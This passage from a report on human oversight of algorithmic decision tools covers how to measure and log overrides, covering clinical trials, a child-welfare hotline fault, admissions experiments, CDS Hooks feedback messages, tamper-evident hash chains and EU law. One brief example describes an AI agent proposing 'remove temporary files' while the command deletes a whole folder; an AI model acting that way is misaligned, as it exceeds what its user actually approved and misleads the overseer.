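- The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the system after long use with people who never had it.

Suppose doctors who have never used a system are right in 80% of cases. When they first use it, they are right in 86%, but after some months they check its answers less carefully and are right in 83%. If the hospital then takes it away, they are right in only 76%, because they are out of practice. The immediate effect is +6 points and the habituation effect is −3, which together give a global effect of +3. The skilling effect is −4.

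Suppose a trial shows the recommendation in a random half of each doctor's cases, and this is enough exposure to produce the same habits. The trial would then compare 83% with 76%, and the measured benefit would be 7 points, more than twice the real one.

The bias can also make a tool look less useful than it is. At the Kenyan clinics that Korom and colleagues studied, clinicians seem to have learned to avoid errors before the tool could flag them. If the clinics had randomised by patient, clinicians would have applied those lessons to the comparison patients too, and the tool's measured benefit would have been smaller.

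Agweyu and colleagues therefore randomised 103 clinicians instead of individual patients in their later trial at the same clinics. A configuration error still gave some comparison clinicians brief access to the tool, and the researchers excluded 254 visits from their main analysis because of possible confusion between the groups. Randomising clinicians also makes a trial less precise, since patients of the same clinician tend to receive similar care. The problem is worse when outcomes are rare. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the trial had 9,691.

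Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that can measure all four effects. Some people always have the system, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered dates. Dividing people among so many schedules makes the estimates noisier, so the design needs many decision-makers and couldn't be used in a court with one or two judges. Imai and colleagues looked for carry-over between cases in Dane County and found none, but they acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

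### When the recommendation is wrong by accident

A technical fault can act as an unplanned experiment, because it changes the recommendation without changing the case. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied such a fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

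Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed incorrect scores for some families. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers chose to investigate 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and around 30% of the rest.

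These figures don't show that the workers spotted the errors, because workers who never looked at the score would also have investigated fewer low-risk families. They could have spotted them, since they had heard the call and could still see the correct records in the county's data system.

A better test compares families who should have had the same score but whose displayed scores differed. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same proportion whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that the score had little influence on those decisions. Yet the share of such families investigated had risen from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool. If the label caused the rise, hiding it should have brought the rate back down, and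 their data don't resolve this conflict.

The fault was also not random, because it affected families with particular kinds of records. Some scores differed only because information, such as who the suspected abuser was, had changed since the call. A recalculated score might therefore include something the worker had heard on the phone but the tool didn't yet have, which would make the worker look better at correcting the tool.

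Researchers don't have to arrange an accident like this, but they can study it only if the organisation kept the scores it displayed and admits the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe it would be unethical to create such errors deliberately in a randomised trial.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) varied the recommendation without showing anyone a score known to be worse. Working with a highly selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle, they trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

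Showing officers the higher of an applicant's two scores made no meaningful difference on average to the applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially. So if officers admitted most high-scoring applicants, it was probably because they and the models responded to similar things in the applications.

The experiment can't show whether the scores were right, because there is no agreed answer to who deserves a place. It also can't show what would have happened without scores. Officers could use the scores to choose which applications to read first, and both models may have been equally useful for that.

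### Asking for a first judgement

Another approach is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the recommendation. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants. They call them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 heart recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. Half answered before seeing the advice and could then change their answer. The others saw the advice first.

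The researchers told the participants that the system was 96% accurate, then made it steadily worse. Its advice was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. The participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten to 58% in the last ten. Only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

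Measuring first judgements helped show that the bad advice had led people to give up correct answers. The accuracy of these judgements didn't decline significantly over the session, so it's unlikely that the participants were just getting tired or that the later recordings were harder.

Judging first was a disappointing safeguard. It didn't improve final accuracy overall, and on the last ten recordings, when the advice was always wrong, participants who had judged first were correct 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. Because there were only two possible answers, those figures are also the override rates. People who had judged first followed the wrong advice 48% of the time, and the others 35%.

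That gap may not hold elsewhere, because each group had only 24 people and the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture in the last ten recordings. But the trial gives a hospital no reason to think that asking for a first judgement will protect patients from a failing system.

A first judgement also isn't quite what the person would have done alone. Someone who knows that advice is coming may try less hard. Earlier advice can also affect later first judgements. Participants who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers as the session went on, even though those answers were no less accurate.

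A first judgement shows what the person would have decided, but in many settings it doesn't show what would have happened as a result. If a doctor first writes "send home", then sees a warning and admits the patient, nobody learns how the patient would have fared at home. This didn't matter in the heart-sound trial, because the researchers already knew the correct classifications.

Timing also matters. While designing its tool, Penda Health considered giving advice only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. Korom and colleagues report that by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to back down. Penda instead set the tool to check each part of the record as soon as the clinician moved on from it. Software that works this way can store the clinician's draft as a first judgement without asking for a separate answer. Where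 a separate answer is necessary, asking for one in only a random sample of cases would save time.

### Letting the recommendation stand at random

The most direct way to learn how a system would do alone is to let it decide some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that a trial could include a group of cases decided this way. An organisation could limit the group to decisions where little is at stake, or where the person thinks the choice is close. It needs to choose at random between the person's decision and the system's only when they differ, because otherwise the outcome of the choice is the same.

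Suppose a loan officer has refused 200 small loans that the system would have approved. The lender picks 20 of them at random and grants them, and 15 borrowers repay. The best estimate is that 75% of the 200 would have repaid, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The lender loses money on the five borrowers who default. The result may not apply to large loans, and officers who know that some refusals will be reversed at random might take less care over them.

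Research on decision markets gives another reason to leave something to chance. In a decision market, an organisation pays people to predict what would happen under each option it is considering, then uses the predictions to choose. Suppose a company has two possible advertising campaigns and asks an adviser how likely each is to succeed. It runs the more promising one and pays the adviser

1 − (forecast − result)²

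where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The adviser privately thinks that campaign A has a 60% chance and campaign B has a 10% chance. An honest adviser gets A chosen and can expect to earn 0.76. But an adviser who claims that A has only a 5% chance gets B chosen and can expect 0.91, because B's failure is easier to predict. The company never runs A, so it never discovers the lie.

The company can remove this temptation by running the favourite with a probability of 95% and the other campaign with a probability of 5%, then dividing the payment by the probability of the campaign it ran. The adviser's expected earnings are then the sum of the expected scores for both forecasts, whichever campaign is the favourite. The adviser earns 1.67 on average by being honest and 1.37 by lying. In general, an adviser on several options can be given an incentive to be honest only if every option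 has some chance of being chosen. The company therefore has to run the weaker campaign occasionally, and when it does, the payment can be up to twenty times the usual maximum.

Undisclosed overrides would undermine this arrangement. If a manager quietly cancelled the lottery whenever it picked the weaker campaign, the adviser could again lie about that campaign without risk. A similar problem arises when a hospital pays a software supplier for the accuracy of only the advice that staff follow. The supplier would lose nothing by giving bad advice of a kind that staff always override.

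### The ethics of withholding and enforcing advice

Withholding advice at random is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the advice helps. In the Dane County experiment, which Harvard University's ethics board approved, the judge still had the police affidavit and the lawyers' statements in court when the printout was withheld. A person made every decision, so this design can be used even where the law forbids machines from making the decision.

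Withholding a tool is harder to justify once there are signs of a benefit. Before the Kenyan trial, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at the same clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The trial still withheld the tool from half of the clinicians, which one could argue was wrong given these results. It found no significant reduction in treatment failure, so the physicians' ratings had not settled whether patients would benefit.

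Consent is another difficulty. Patients in the Kenyan trial could withdraw. The Dane County analysis depended on arrestees not knowing whether the judge had seen a recommendation, but a court could tell arrestees that an experiment is under way without telling them which group they are in.

Enforcing a recommendation at random raises a stronger objection, because it can override a person who has noticed something important that the system did not account for. In bail cases, though, an evaluator would need to enforce only recommendations to release, because all the missing outcomes are for people the judge jailed. Enforcing recommendations to jail would take away people's freedom without supplying any of those outcomes.

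Releasing people against a judge's wishes still puts the public at risk, so the judge would need the power to exclude dangerous defendants, but only before the draw and on the record. If judges could quietly veto a release after the draw, they would tend to remove the most dangerous people from the sample, and the tool would look safer than it is.

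## What a decision log must hold

A decision log records the system's recommendation, the human action, the reason and the outcome in each case. If an organisation hasn't stored the recommendations, even a well-designed experiment may be impossible to evaluate.

An invented case shows what a decision log needs. A patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The hospital's software recommends keeping patients in hospital if it estimates their risk of a heart attack within 30 days at 10% or more, and it estimates this patient's risk at 12%. The duty doctor decides to send the patient home, but a consultant cancels the discharge two hours later. The next day the patient has a heart attack on the ward and survives.

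### Ten fields and the questions they answer

| Field | Entry in this case | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Age, pulse, blood pressure, heart tracing and first blood test at 14:02 | What information did the system have? |
| System version and threshold | Version 3.1; threshold 10%, down from 15% the week before | Would another version or rule have led to different advice? |
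| Recommendation as displayed | "Keep in hospital" in a yellow box, with no risk figure | What did the doctor have on the screen? |
| Whether and when anyone opened it | The duty doctor at 14:05; the consultant never | Could the advice have influenced the decision? |
| First judgement | "Send home", entered at 14:01 | What did the doctor think before seeing the advice? |
| Action, and who took it | The duty doctor ordered a discharge at 14:09 | Did anyone override the recommendation? |
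| Reason | "Normal heart scan at another hospital last month" | What did the doctor know that wasn't in the inputs? |
| Later changes | The consultant cancelled the discharge at 16:10, after a second blood test | Did the decision stand? |
| Outcome | Heart attack on the ward the next day; survived | What happened to the patient? |
| Probability of display | 80% | How much should this case count in a comparison with cases where the advice was hidden? |

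The log should timestamp the inputs because patient records keep changing. An evaluator who opened this patient's chart a month later would find the second blood test, and a risk score recalculated from that chart would use information the software never had. If someone enters the data more than once, the log should keep every attempt, as the European bank's risk management system did with loan applications.

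The log must record the display as well as the score, because a doctor who sees a yellow box may respond differently from one who sees "12%". Some software also preselects the recommended option, so a doctor in a hurry can accept it by pressing "continue".

A person's own judgement, made before they see the AI's recommendation, helps distinguish agreement from deference. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, but we can't tell from that figure alone how often they were deferring to it. The EDPS suggests asking people for their own decision first when the task isn't urgent.

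The log should identify each person who made a decision, at least by a code. Some organisations have a second person check important decisions, which EDPS calls the four-eyes principle. The second person may review the first person's decision or judge the case without seeing it. A log that stores only the agreed result can't show which of them departed from the recommendation, or whether the second opinion was independent.

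An outcome entry should include its date and source, and whether the person who determined the outcome had seen the recommendation. "Unknown" must be a separate value from "nothing happened".

The probability of display applies only if the hospital randomizes whether to show the recommendation. Suppose it shows the recommendation in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, because doctors want help with severe cases. The table shows how many patients deteriorate.

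| | Recommendation shown | Recommendation hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 24 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Mild cases | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All cases | 25 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

The bottom row makes the recommendation look harmful, although patients of both kinds did better when the doctor saw it. To correct this, an evaluator divides each count by the probability that such a case would fall in that column. With the recommendation shown, the estimate for all 200 patients is 24/0.8 + 1/0.2 = 35 deteriorations, or 17.5%. With it hidden, the estimate is 8/0.2 + 8/0.8 = 50, or 25%. If the log records this probability for each case, the evaluator doesn't have to reconstruct how the hospital sorted its patients.

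### The same patient in three logs

A log of final decisions would show only that the hospital kept this patient in and that the patient had a heart attack the next day. An auditor would see a good decision. An auditor who also knew that the software recommends admission for high-risk patients might naturally assume that it had done so here and that the doctors had agreed. The log would contain no sign that a doctor had tried to send the patient home.

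Suppose the hospital also logged clicks, and the auditor could see that somebody dismissed the recommendation at 14:09. The entries seem to conflict, because the patient stayed in hospital anyway. Perhaps the doctor closed the box and then followed its advice, as some doctors seem to have done in the blood pressure trial. Perhaps the software had recommended discharge and the doctor was right to reject it. Both explanations are wrong, and the auditor can't choose between them without the text of the recommendation.

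With the full record, the auditor can see that the software recommended admission and the duty doctor overrode it, relying on a scan from elsewhere. The consultant later reached the same answer as the software without opening its recommendation, after a blood test that the software didn't have. So the advice was sound, but it probably did not keep the patient in hospital. The duty doctor might have mentioned the recommendation to the consultant in conversation, which no log would show. Under the old threshold of 15%, the software would have recommended discharge, so the managers who lowered the threshold deserve some credit for the advice.

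The auditor still wouldn't know whether the patient would have survived at home. One case is also weak evidence about whether the software is generally reliable or the duty doctor's overrides are generally bad.

### When to write each entry

Software should store each recommendation before anyone can act on it. If it creates the entry only when a doctor responds, the log will omit every recommendation that doctors ignored, and those cases probably differ from the rest.

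Nobody should overwrite an entry. When the consultant cancels the discharge, the log should get a new line with its own timestamp, and the 14:09 line should stay as it was. Typing mistakes should also be corrected on a new line, because a correction that replaces the original looks the same as a change made to hide something.

A decision log needs separate codes for "not seen" and "seen and rejected". A recommendation can go unheeded because the software didn't display it, nobody opened it, someone opened it and did nothing, or someone rejected it. Only rejection is clearly a judgement about the advice. When a recommendation pops up automatically, a record that it was opened is little evidence that anyone read it. The time it stayed on screen can help, since a doctor can't read a page in half a second, but a page left open for ten minutes may mean that the doctor went to another patient.

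Planted test cases give better evidence of attention. EDPS describes airport software that inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. A hospital could do something similar with fictional patients. The log would have to mark these cases so that evaluators don't count them as real.

The log should record a change of threshold as an override of every case it affects, with the date, the old and new values, and the name of whoever approved it. Suppose the software recommended admission for 40 patients a week under the old threshold, and doctors overrode 12 of those recommendations (30%). The new threshold adds 30 lower-risk patients a week, and doctors override 23 of the added recommendations. The override rate rises to 35 out of 70 (50%), although doctors treat the original group exactly as before. An evaluator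 who didn't know about the change might conclude that doctors had lost confidence in the software.

The hospital should also keep the model, its settings and the code that prepares its inputs, so that it can run the old version again. Wallis and Whitley's study of economic forecasts was possible only because an archive had done this. The hospital still needs to store the original recommendation, because a language model can give different answers to the same question and an outside supplier may withdraw the version the hospital was using.

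### Accepted or overridden: the CDS Hooks message

Hospitals often buy advice software from one company and their patient records system from another, so the supplier of the advice may never find out what clinicians did with it. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a technical standard for connecting the two, includes a message for this purpose. (HL7 is an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data.)

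When a clinician opens a chart or signs an order, the records system sends the advice software a request with a unique number and, in many cases, the patient data it needs. The advice software replies with "cards", which can contain information or suggestions such as a different drug. If the clinician responds to a card, the records system can send back a feedback message with the following contents:

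- the card's identifier
- the outcome, which is either "accepted" or "overridden"
- the identifiers of any suggestions the clinician accepted
- a reason for an override, as a code, a typed comment or both (optional)
- the time of the response

Together with the original request and the card, this covers several of the ten fields. But HL7 makes feedback voluntary on both sides, saying that advice software "may" accept it and records systems "should" be able to send it. The message also has no field for who responded, the final order or what happened to the patient.

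The largest gap concerns ignored cards. If a clinician doesn't interact with a card, the records system sends the supplier no feedback, partly because the clinician may still act on the card later. Suppose a supplier sends 1,000 cards and hears that clinicians accepted 300 and overrode 200. It could report an acceptance rate of 60%, but if clinicians ignored the other 500, they accepted only 30%. Feedback can also be missing because the records system didn't display the card or because the card lacked an identifier.

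A suggestion marked "accepted" may also have been adjusted. Strickland (2021), in *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*, a post in a forum for people who build these systems, gives the example of software that suggests a broad category of diagnosis and leaves the clinician to pick a specific one. The message identifies the suggestion but not the clinician's choice. Strickland asked for a field for that choice, but the current version, 2.0.1, still includes only the suggestion's identifier.

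Suppliers may not always have wanted this information. In *Hook-response*, Cardon (2019) asked in the same forum how advice software could learn what users did. Another contributor replied that the standard had once had a channel for this, but its editors had removed it in 2018 because, he had heard, no advice software was using it. HL7 added the current feedback message after version 1.0.

HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026) shows that version 3 was in preparation in late November. The working text in HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback* still allows only the same two outcomes. Version 2.0.1 has no common list of override reasons, which makes hospitals hard to compare. This may change, because a draft of version 3 contains HL7's *CodeSystem non adherence reason codes*. A third outcome for "displayed, no response" would probably help evaluators more than a better list of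 reasons, because they currently can't count the cards that clinicians saw.

### International standards for AI logs

Standards bodies are also writing general rules for AI logs, partly to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard, describes a log entry as combining parts such as a time, a source, an event type and the data itself. It lists a "user override event" as an example of an event type. It also recommends that entries follow the order of events where technically feasible. An evaluator needs that order to tell an initial judgement from a revised one.

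The draft leaves companies to decide which events to log according to the risk each event poses, and ISO/IEC acknowledges that developers often can't know what is important until a system is running. This approach is reasonable for software faults but less suitable for overrides, because a company that starts logging them only after noticing a problem will have no earlier cases for comparison.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, lists user interventions among the events that trigger a log entry. But most of the required contents it lists concern software errors, such as error codes, failed operations and attempts at recovery. A doctor who rejects advice from working software hasn't caused a software error, so a company could follow the list closely without storing the advice next to the decision.

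CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a 2026 European draft that builds on the international one, has a similar limitation. It defines traceability under the AI Act as being able to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that a regulator or provider can check that it stayed within its intended purpose. Someone could reconstruct that without learning whether anybody took the system's advice. The draft's definition of an event is more helpful because it includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so software could log an event when nobody has responded to an alert after an hour.

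A companion draft on human oversight, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate requirements for functions to disregard, override and reverse an output. Logs would benefit from the same division. A clerk might disregard a recommendation by leaving it unused, override it by making a different decision, or reverse the system's action by restoring a benefit payment it has already stopped. In the last case, the delay before the reversal may itself cause harm.

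*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the international draft had reached its final voting stage and the European logging draft was out for comment.

### Making changes to the log detectable

A hospital that faces a complaint may be tempted to alter its log. ISO/IEC counts checking the data for tampering as part of logging. A common way to check is with a hash, a short string that a program calculates from the data. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash.

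Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. The editor can update the hash stored in entry 41, but this changes entry 41, so its own hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 42, and so on to the end of the log.

An administrator with full access could still recalculate the whole chain. The hospital can guard against this by sending the latest hash to an outside body every evening. That body receives no patient data but can show later that the chain has changed. The only entries an administrator could then rewrite without anyone noticing are those made since the last hash was sent.

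This method can reveal that someone changed an entry, but it can't show that the original entry was true or reveal a decision that nobody logged. If the software numbered its recommendations consecutively as it produced them, missing numbers in the log would expose some of the unlogged decisions.

Hash chains can also conflict with privacy, because deleting a patient's data from the middle of a chain breaks it. The hospital can keep the data in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. It should combine the data with a long random number before calculating the hash, and delete that number together with the data. Otherwise someone could guess a short entry such as "discharged", calculate the hash and see whether it matched.

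### Edited drafts and approved actions

When an AI system drafts a letter or a piece of code, the human contribution is the difference between the stored draft and the final version. A program can find that difference. The usual measure of its size is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. If a 200-word draft letter to a patient says "Do not restart the blood thinner" and the doctor deletes "not", the edit distance is only one word, or 0.5% of the letter, but the doctor has reversed its most important instruction. If another doctor replaces 60 words to make a letter friendlier and leaves the medical advice unchanged, the edit distance is 60 times as large.

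In code, too, the size of an edit doesn't show how much it matters. Changing "age > 18" to "age >= 18" adds one character and makes 18-year-olds eligible for a service, while a program that tidies the layout may alter every line without affecting what the code does. Code does allow a better test, because an evaluator can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but the test covers only the inputs the evaluator thinks to try. Testing ages 17 and 19, for example, would miss the change in eligibility at 18.

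When an AI drafts prose, someone has to read the edits people make to it. A reviewer could sort them into changes of fact, instruction and style, preferably without knowing how the case turned out. A random sample would show roughly how often people correct the substance of a draft. The reviewer could also read every edit to a dose, a date or a word such as "not", since these edits are short and often serious.

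The comparison also depends on which drafts the log contains. A user may reject three drafts by asking the system to try again, then accept the fourth unchanged. A log with only the last draft would show perfect adherence. Storing every draft, along with the instructions that led to it, would show how much of the fourth came from the user's complaints about the others.

A related problem arises when AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or sending emails, ask a person to approve each action. The log should record the exact action proposed, the description the person saw, the person's response and what the agent then did, because these can differ. For example, a request to "remove temporary files" may describe a command that deletes a whole folder, and a person who approves it has agreed only to the description.

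Many approvals come from standing permission, which a user gives by telling the agent to stop asking about a certain kind of action. Suppose an agent takes or proposes 50 actions. The user approves 10, rejects 1, and has given standing permission that covers the other 39. The overall approval rate of 98% (49 of 50) overstates the support for the agent's judgement, because the user considered only 11 actions and rejected one of them (9%). Standing permission is a rule for every case it covers, so the log should treat it like a change of threshold.

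### The costs of a full record

Every field takes time or has some other drawback, and the reason field causes the most trouble, as the junk entries in Riyadh showed. Requiring people to explain only overrides also makes it quicker to agree, so it may discourage them from overriding bad advice.

Asking doctors for a full reason in a random sample of cases would reduce both problems. If doctors override 10,000 recommendations a year and the software prompts them to explain one in twenty, the hospital gets 500 explanations. If 30% of them mention information missing from the inputs, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether to give the software more data. The prompt should appear only after the decision is final, and should also appear in some cases where the doctor agreed with the recommendation.

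EDPS discusses sampling as a way to review automated decisions, and recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. A hospital could use the same approach to ask doctors for their reasons in only some cases, provided the log stores each case's chance of selection so that evaluators can weight the answers. Problems outside the sample may go unnoticed, as EDPS also notes for reviews. A sample can show why doctors usually override the software, but it may not include the reason for a particular override that later ends in a death.

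Logging can also change the decisions it records. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A low override rate in such an office would reflect pressure from managers more than the quality of the algorithm. Virginia's 15% limit on formal overrides gave pretrial officers a similar reason not to record their disagreements.

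EDPS argues that people can exercise judgement only if they don't fear consequences for overriding the system, and that investigators should look for faults in procedures and design before blaming the operator. A hospital could apply this by letting evaluators read individual entries, showing managers only totals, and setting no target for the override rate. Staff may still doubt that the hospital will keep to these rules once a patient has died.

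A full record contains sensitive information about patients and shows, for example, which staff work slowly or ignore advice. ISO/IEC allows organisations to limit what they log for privacy reasons, and VDE's summary includes user identities only where privacy permits. But without any identity, an evaluator can't tell whether fifty rejected alerts were rejected by fifty doctors or by one. Replacing names with codes and keeping the key elsewhere preserves that distinction. It gives little protection when only one doctor is on the night shift, because anyone with the rota could identify them from the time of the entry.

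Storing images costs far more than storing text. At 10 kilobytes per entry, a log of 10,000 recommendations a day would take up about 37 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. If each entry also contained a copy of a 200-megabyte scan, the log would grow by 2 terabytes a day. The hospital can instead store a reference to the scan in its image archive, plus a hash to show that nobody has replaced it.

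Apart from any legal duty, how long to keep the log depends on when the outcome becomes known. VDE's summary of the international draft recommends long-term storage only for logs that a law or regulation requires. For irreversible harm, CEN's draft would have companies keep logs until somebody can identify and attribute the harm. CEN's rule suits evaluators better. Pennsylvania's sentencing tool predicted convictions within three years of leaving prison, so a court that deleted its logs after two years could not have fully checked any of the predictions.

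## Legal duties to record overrides, and the liability that discourages it

Few laws require anything like a full decision log. The European Union's AI Act gives people the power to override a high-risk system, but no article expressly requires a record of the override. EU banking law requires banks to document overrides and check how those loans turned out. But a lawyer or manager can use such a record against the person who overrode the recommendation, which gives people a reason not to record their overrides.

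### The EU AI Act

As of December 2026, the Act's logging and oversight rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and some work in courts and policing. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

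The main duties are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act:

- Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These include events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring the system in use.
- Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the person overseeing it can decide not to use it, or can "disregard, override or reverse" its output.
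- Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers (the organisations that use the system) must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

A provider could reasonably treat overrides as relevant events under Article 12, since a sudden rise in them may mean the system is failing. But the Act doesn't explicitly require providers to log overrides or to store each recommendation with the final decision.

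The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a record of overrides in its special rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a police database. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify the people who checked. The rule doesn't explicitly require the log to record what they decided, so an evaluator may not be able to tell whether they accepted the match.

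Six months is also too short for many outcomes to appear, such as the later convictions that Pennsylvania's sentencing tool predicted. The Act requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which could mean several years for such a tool, but an organisation might treat the six-month minimum as enough.

Many systems will remain exempt from these duties for longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption applies to a whole type and model, so if a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a diagnostic device in July 2028, another unit of the same design bought by a private clinic in 2029 would also be exempt. The European Commission can also limit the logging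 and oversight duties for AI in some products if other EU law protects people equally well.

Technical standards may determine what companies log in practice, because the Act presumes that a system built to a harmonised standard complies with the matching legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management. The drafters of the logging standard therefore still have time to require systems to log overrides.

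### Overrides of bank ratings

Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and some EU banks calculate how much using their own models, which sort borrowers into grades by their risk of default. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation lets staff override a grade, but the bank must document when staff may override the model's inputs or outputs and who may approve it. The bank must also record each override and who was responsible, and analyse how the overridden loans performed, including the results for individual staff members.

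Suppose a model gives 10,000 firms a grade with a predicted default rate of 4%. Analysts move 2,000 of them to a better grade, which already contains 10,000 firms and has a predicted rate of 2%. Over the next year, 76 of the 2,000 default (3.8%), as do 200 of the firms already in the better grade. This analysis would show that the analysts were mostly wrong and the model was about right. Someone who saw only the final grades would count 276 defaults among 12,000 firms, or 2.3%, and might conclude that the model was too optimistic.

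European guidance reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) separates overrides of inputs from overrides of outputs. Replacing a firm's reported profit with a lower figure overrides an input, while moving the firm from grade 5 to grade 4 overrides an output. Analysts may also use judgement to answer questions that are part of the model, such as how well a firm is managed. These answers aren't overrides, but banks need clear criteria so that different analysts answer consistently.

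The guidance also applies to people who build the models. According to Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters*, a bank that adds human judgement to a statistical model should analyse the effect on the model's performance and document the reasons and the experts involved. Few other fields have similar guidance, although a developer's judgement affects every recommendation the model later makes.

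Banks have a strong incentive to comply because they need permission to use their own models and must meet the legal requirements to get it (ECB, 2026). Under rules published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), supervisors must check that banks compare predictions with actual results at least once a year. The staff who validate the models must be independent of those who make the loans. Their pay must not depend on lending, whereas the pay of the loan officers who re-entered customers' details did.

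Even this record can't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. Changing a grade may also change the interest rate or loan size, which can itself affect the risk of default. The duty applies to the rating, not the decision to lend, so an officer who turns away a well-rated customer has not overridden anything under this rule.

### Health software, Canadian agencies and British guidance

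In the United States, a 2024 federal rule on certified health-records software came close to requiring a log of responses to alerts. The software had to let users give feedback on certain kinds of decision support, and let hospitals export that feedback along with the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. This part of the rule covered "evidence-based" support, such as a drug-interaction warning, but not predictive models, such as a sepsis score. It also required software companies to provide the feedback function but did not require clinicians to use it. In December 2025 the government proposed cutting back the certification programme, including its requirements for AI.

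Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before using an automated system. The agency must state whether people will be able to override the system and whether it will log the overrides. Answering "yes" improves the project's score but is not required for the project to proceed. The agency must at least consider logging before it launches the system, when adding a log is easiest.

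*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, including Canada's directive. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. The last group includes 2020 guidance from the UK Information Commissioner, which warns that a decision can still count as automated if a person merely rubber-stamps it. A 2025 statute has since written the test of meaningful human involvement into British law.

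The Commissioner's guidance also recommends logging AI decisions, whether the people affected contested them, and whether the organisation then changed them. Such a log would capture a benefit refusal reversed on appeal, but not one that a caseworker quietly prevented by overriding the system's advice.

Some guidance treats frequent agreement with an AI system as a sign that people are not really deciding. An organisation could respond by encouraging a few overrides for show. If a system is right 97% of the time, competent reviewers should rarely override it, so the override rate is a poor test of whether they are paying attention.

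The table compares the five sets of rules by what they would let an evaluator work out about a system's accuracy.

| Rules | Record of overrides | Could an evaluator work out the system's accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not expressly required | Only if the provider or deployer chooses to store recommendations, decisions and outcomes |
| EU bank capital rules | Required, with the person responsible | Largely, for customers who received loans |
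| US health-software rule of 2024 | The action taken, if the user gives feedback | Not from this record alone, which has no outcomes and leaves out predictive models |
| Canada's impact assessment | The agency must state whether it will keep one | Only if the agency keeps one and also tracks outcomes |
| UK guidance of 2020 | Recommended for decisions changed after a challenge | No, because earlier overrides would be missing |

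### Blame and bail in Kentucky

People may follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame, even if it tells them nothing new. Albright examined this possibility using about 131,000 bail cases in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. A pretrial officer scored each defendant's risk from 0 to 24, then described the case to a judge by phone. The officer reported the score only as low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24).

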